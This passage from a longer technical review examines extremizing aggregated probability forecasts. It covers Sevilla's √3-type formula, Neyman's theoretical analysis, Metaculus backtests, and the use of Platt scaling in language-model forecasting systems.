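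The theorem requires each report to be the expected value of a better-informed estimate, and log odds do not meet this requirement. The coin of unknown bias shows why, though neither Sevilla nor the paper gives this calculation. After one head, the probability of heads tomorrow is 2/3 and the log odds are 0.693. A second flip has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, which would raise the log odds to 1.099, and a 1/3 chance of landing tails, which would return them to 0. The expected log odds after the second flip are 0.732, which is higher than the current 0.693, while the expected probability is still 2/3. The discrepancy in log odds grows with more information. After one head, the expected log odds of the coin's true bias are 1.

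Neyman argued that the factor should ultimately come from data, and he had two other reservations about the draft proposal. He doubted that the approximation ratio was the right measure of success and preferred the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the expected log score is when using the pooled forecast instead of the true probability. He also found it unclear what a prior in log odds means here, since the theorem was about estimates of real-valued quantities. In his thesis, he leaves open whether pooling log odds around a prior, as Sevilla's rule does, has a good worst-case guarantee under Kullback–Leibler divergence.

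The thesis does provide a separate justification for pooling log odds. Suppose the prior is 50% and each forecaster sees a noisy measurement. The measurements follow a joint normal distribution, centred on one set of values if the event will happen and on the opposite values if it won't. Neyman proves that the correct forecast is then a weighted sum of the forecasters' log odds. If the measurements are equally informative and any two have a correlation of ρ given the outcome, the weights reduce to a single factor:

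d = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This formula has the same form as the one for the effective number of separate sources in the overlap model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar. It gives the same factors as Sevilla's formula if ρ is about 0.55 for two forecasters, rising to 0.58 for large groups. Using Sevilla's formula therefore amounts to a guess that the forecasters' evidence is moderately correlated. For ten forecasters, d would be 3.6 if the correlation were 0.2, and 1.1 if it were 0.9.

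*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* analyses the worst case for log odds directly, but only for two forecasters whose evidence is independent given a hidden state of the world. The best factor is the one that minimizes the largest possible excess in expected squared error over a fully informed forecast. If the prior is unknown, this factor is about 1.03 when the hidden state is the outcome itself, and 1.17 when the state only makes the outcome more or less likely. In the first case, a factor of 2 would be exactly right if the prior were known. Not knowing the prior therefore removes almost all the benefit of extremizing, even when the evidence is independent.

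When the prior is known but the possible states are not, the best factor found is 1.31, close to Sevilla's 1.29 for two forecasters. The similarity is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the measure of success and the treatment of the prior are both different. The rule with the 1.31 factor subtracts 0.50 times the prior's log odds, while Sevilla's rule with the same factor would subtract 0.31 times. The result also does not support factors near 1.73 for larger groups.

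### Using the spread of the forecasts

Neyman suspected that a fixed factor could be improved by considering how much the forecasts vary, as the overlap model already does. Ten forecasts between 68% and 72% would then need less extremizing than ten that range from 40% to 90%.

For two forecasters, using the spread cannot improve the theorem's guarantee, because 0.760 is the limit for every method. Whether it can for larger groups is an open question. The spread is also an imperfect clue to whether forecasters share evidence, since forecasters with separate evidence can agree by chance, as in the coin example.

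## How the formula has performed on resolved questions

Sevilla tested the formula on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With a baseline of 50%, it beat the plain geometric mean of odds and roughly matched the best factor he could find in hindsight. With a baseline of 35.7%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", it beat every other method he tried.

| Method | Brier, recency-weighted | Log, recency-weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
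|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, baseline 35.7% | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.120 | 0.377 |
| Geometric mean of odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55 weighted, 1.50 unweighted) | 0.111 | 0.350 | 0.126 | 0.391 |
| Formula, baseline 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 | 0.126 | 0.393 |
| Mean of probabilities, best factor in hindsight (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.410 |
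| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.439 |

The recency-weighted scores are for pools that give newer forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does. If 78 people have forecast, the newest forecast counts about 13 times as much as the middle one by date. This weighting improved the log score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.040, more than the additional 0.019 gained by extremizing with the formula and a 50% baseline.

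A critic of Sevilla's September 2021 post predicted that the geometric mean of odds would lose its advantage over the mean of probabilities once each was extremized by its own best factor. With those factors, its lead in weighted log score shrank from 0.022 to 0.005 but did not disappear. Most of the advantage had therefore come from giving more extreme forecasts.

The test provides little evidence on whether the factor should depend on the number of forecasters. In a similar set of about 850 Metaculus questions, most had between 34 and 188 forecasters, and the formula gives factors of 1.70 to 1.73 across that range, so Sevilla was in effect testing a constant of about 1.7. The scores also barely distinguish this constant from 1.55, so they support moderate extremizing on Metaculus but not √3 in particular.

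### How much hindsight helped

The 35.7% baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known the figure until the questions resolved. Sevilla acknowledged this but thought the result was still encouraging if the rate was stable.

Sevilla checked stability in two ways. Resampling the questions measures only chance variation and can't reveal a trend, because it mixes old and new questions. The running rate is more informative, although it smooths out recent changes because it always includes the oldest questions. Its median was 31%. With d = 1.73, a pooled forecast of 20% would fall to 14% with that baseline and to 12% with a baseline of 35.7%. Hindsight therefore probably helped only a little. Scoring the rule with the rate known at the time of each question would have settled this, but Sevilla did not do so.

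The comparison with Metaculus's own prediction, which comes from a proprietary algorithm, is weaker because that prediction was scored on only 774 of the 899 questions. It had a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.361. The formula with a 50% baseline appears to do better on log score and equally well on Brier score, but the missing 125 questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

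Sevilla also gave no margins of error for the differences between methods. All the methods used the same questions, so he could have estimated these by comparing the methods question by question and resampling the differences. Without margins of error, it's unclear how easily a gain of 0.005 in Brier score could arise by chance.

With the 50% baseline, the formula scored almost the same as the 1.55 factor, even though Sevilla chose that factor to fit these questions and the formula has nothing to fit. In that respect, the formula's result is stronger than it looks. But when he proposed the formula, which gives a factor of about 1.7, he already knew from an earlier test that 1.5 worked on Metaculus questions, so his decision to recommend it was not entirely independent of the data, although the theory was.

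### The dispute over underconfidence

The earlier test took place in the comments on the September 2021 post. A commenter, Simon M, scored several pooling methods on about 850 Metaculus questions, and an extremized version of the geometric mean of odds came out narrowly behind. Sevilla said this lowered his confidence in extremizing. Neyman suggested a smaller factor, and when Sevilla tried 1.5, the extremized forecast scored best on recent questions.

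Sevilla concluded that it had been silly to recommend a fixed factor, since the right one depends on the forecasters and their topics. He advised people to check which factors would have worked on past questions from the same community. Three months later, he partly reversed this advice by proposing the formula.

Simon M thought the past success of a factor of 1.5 was a poor guide to the future. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts had been underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% since, so extremizing had corrected underconfidence that the community was already correcting itself. Simon M also pointed out that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, and advised against extremizing the community's forecasts from then on.

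Sevilla replied that a community's confidence should change gradually, so recent questions should be a reasonable guide to the next ones. He gave a factor fitted to the last 100 questions about a 70% chance of beating the plain geometric mean of odds on the next 100. Simon M found the point about gradual change the most persuasive of Sevilla's arguments, and tested the method by repeatedly fitting the factor to the previous 100 questions. Over the last 200 or so questions, the extremized forecast was ahead by so little that he offered to bet against Sevilla at 70% odds.

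This rolling test is the fairest of the Metaculus tests because it sets each factor without using the outcomes that factor is scored on. The near tie suggests extremizing had become mostly harmless but not very useful. Sevilla's later test on 899 questions doesn't overturn this, because it combines questions from the years when forecasts were underconfident with newer ones. Separate scores for the two periods would have been much more informative.

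Simon M also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's forecasts, and less still when the forecasts come from a betting market. This fits the idea that the factor should reflect separate evidence, since people who have seen the community's forecast may already have moved towards it.

### Putting the formula into software

The R package *aggutils* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a function that applies the formula. The function calculates d from the number of forecasts and multiplies the mean log odds by it. It always uses a baseline of 50%, so it does not implement the version that scored best on Metaculus.

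The function also adjusts forecasts of 0% and 100%, because their log odds are infinite and a single 0% would force the pooled forecast to 0%, whatever the other forecasts were. It replaces each 0% with the 5th percentile of the other forecasts, and each 100% with the 95th. This is a sensible protection against careless answers, but it also discards the certainty of someone who knows the outcome.

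Another function in the package is meant to do the opposite of extremizing, by trimming the most confident forecasts on the side the average favours. Its documentation recommends it for crowds with some overconfident members, so users must still judge whether their crowd has such members.

### Platt scaling and the AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts with large language models. Ten runs of OpenAI's o3 model research a question independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements, searches for more evidence, and replaces the average with its own correction if its confidence in the correction is high. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling with a multiplier of √3, the formula's best-known constant.

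Applying Platt scaling to the geometric mean of odds is the same as extremizing it, and the added constant sets the baseline. For a large group, Sevilla's rule with the 35.7% baseline is therefore Platt scaling with a multiplier of 1.73 and a constant of 0.43, both set in advance.

Platt scaling differs in that it also works on a single forecast, such as the supervisor's. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem does not justify this use, since the formula gives d = 1 for one forecaster and only 1.625 for ten. Alur and colleagues fixed the multiplier mainly to avoid overfitting, which any reasonable number chosen in advance would also do.

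They compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which draws yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from sources such as economic data:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (mean of ten forecasts) | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling, multiplier fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
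| Platt scaling, fitted to the other questions in the benchmark | 0.1071 |

The fixed multiplier did almost as well as one fitted to the same benchmark, and better than scaling fitted to other data. This is the best evidence for Sevilla's idea that a number chosen in advance can be safer than one fitted to other data. But it comes from only one benchmark, and the report gives no margin of error for the gain from scaling.

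The supervisor may also have contributed to the fall from 0.1140 to 0.1076, since 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system. With the supervisor but no scaling, the score was 0.1125. The extremized geometric mean of odds scored 0.0055 better than the plain mean without using the supervisor, so extremizing itself probably improved the score by about 0.005.

The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% had little room to improve. A multiplier of √3 turns 70% into 81%, which lowers the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

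In hindsight, the best multiplier was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for the human superforecasters on the same questions. The formula gives 1.60 for the superforecasters, because their pooled forecast was the median of about eight people, though their best multiplier was very close to √3. The gap between 1.72 and 2.27 is more informative than that match, because it means the right amount of extremizing depends on who is forecasting, even when the questions are the same.

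Leaked outcomes could have inflated the best multiplier. The researchers tested the system on past events and estimate that about 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. If a leak reveals that an event happened and the model's forecast is still only 95%, pushing it towards 100% improves the score. But the leaks were probably too small to explain the gain. In a version without the supervisor or scaling, setting the forecast to 50% on every heavily suspect question raised the Brier score by only 0.0007.

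### A later test in which √3 made forecasts worse

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) at Bridgewater and MIT obtained the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When they applied the same multiplier to forecasts by GPT-5.1, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They were testing Platt scaling as an alternative to their own method, which trains a model to reconcile forecasts for related events.

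| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast before scaling | Ten runs combined | One run |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Brier score before √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after √3 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The two studies' scores before scaling are not comparable, because the questions differ and the later study gives its 243 market questions as much total weight as its 1,344 others. The increase of 0.0025 is small, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant. But scaling by √3 clearly did not produce the improvement one would expect from the earlier report.

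The most likely explanation is that the later study scaled single runs. An appendix calls the input an ensemble mean, but its score exactly matches the single run's. A single run contains random error, and multiplying its log odds multiplies that error too. Averaging runs before scaling removes much of the error.

This can reverse the result even if the model hedges by the same amount in both cases. For example, suppose the right forecast is 85%, which is 1.73 in log odds. Each run of the model is equally likely to give log odds of 0 or 2, so the average is only 1.

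- Averaging the runs in log odds gives 1, or 73%. Multiplying by √3 corrects this to exactly 85%.
- Scaling the runs separately leaves the 50% forecast where it is and moves the 88% forecast to 97%. The average squared distance from the right forecast rises from 0.062 to 0.068.

The GPT-5.1 runs seem to have been noisier than the o3 runs. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0100, compared with 0.0042 for o3. These reductions imply that separate runs on the same question typically varied by about 11 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7 for o3.

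Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would *not* happen. The two answers should add up to 100%. Scaling by √3 raised the average squared deviation from 0.047 to 0.076, whereas averaging ten runs cut it to 0.011. Much of the inconsistency was therefore random error, which scaling amplified. For example, if a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, scaling raises the total from 110% to 117%.

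Scaling the ten-run average of GPT-5.1 would test this explanation directly, but the paper reports no such result. GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3. The prompt is an unlikely cause because it included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence. If the warning had any effect, it should have made the forecasts more cautious, leaving more for extremizing to correct.

### Hedging is not the same as separate evidence

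Ten runs of one model, unlike ten people, have little separate evidence to combine, because they share the same training and often find the same news. Neyman's formula for correlated measurements gives a factor close to 1 in such cases. The best multiplier was 2.27, which suggests that extremizing mainly corrects the model's tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%.

In one of Alur and colleagues' examples of that caution, o3 was asked whether a swimming world record would survive another month. Given that the record had stood for 14 years, o3 estimated its chance of surviving a random week at above 99%. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unlikely events. Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training on human feedback. If so, a new training method could change the right multiplier even if the model finds the same evidence.

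Separate runs sometimes find different evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Only one run took into account that the site used static maps, which take years to update, and it forecast 28%. The mean was 57%. The site did not make the change, so extremizing the mean by √3, to 62%, would have made the forecast worse.

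Disagreement may even call for opposite corrections when pooling people's forecasts and when pooling a model's runs. Neyman favoured more extremizing when people disagree. Murphy tried a rule that pulls the average of a model's runs closer to 50% when the runs disagree, on the view that the disagreement is noise, but it worked best with the pull set to zero. The rule could not push forecasts away from 50%, so this result does not show whether extremizing would have helped.

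### Fitted scaling in other language-model forecasts

Murphy also fitted Platt scaling to past forecasts instead of fixing the multiplier. This produced no statistically clear overall gain on ForecastBench for a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, it added 1.48 points on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Starting from an index of 70, that gain would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.081.

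The gain for Kimi K2.5 was only half as large, 0.72 points, when the model also received the crowd's forecast. Murphy explains that the crowd's forecast is already very informative, which leaves less to recalibrate. A multiplier fitted to a model working alone may therefore be too large when the model is also given market prices.

Fitted Platt scaling has also helped bots in Metaculus tournaments, improving their Brier score by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But such a gain may not come from extremizing, because the fitted multiplier can be below 1 and the added constant can correct a tendency to say "yes" too often.
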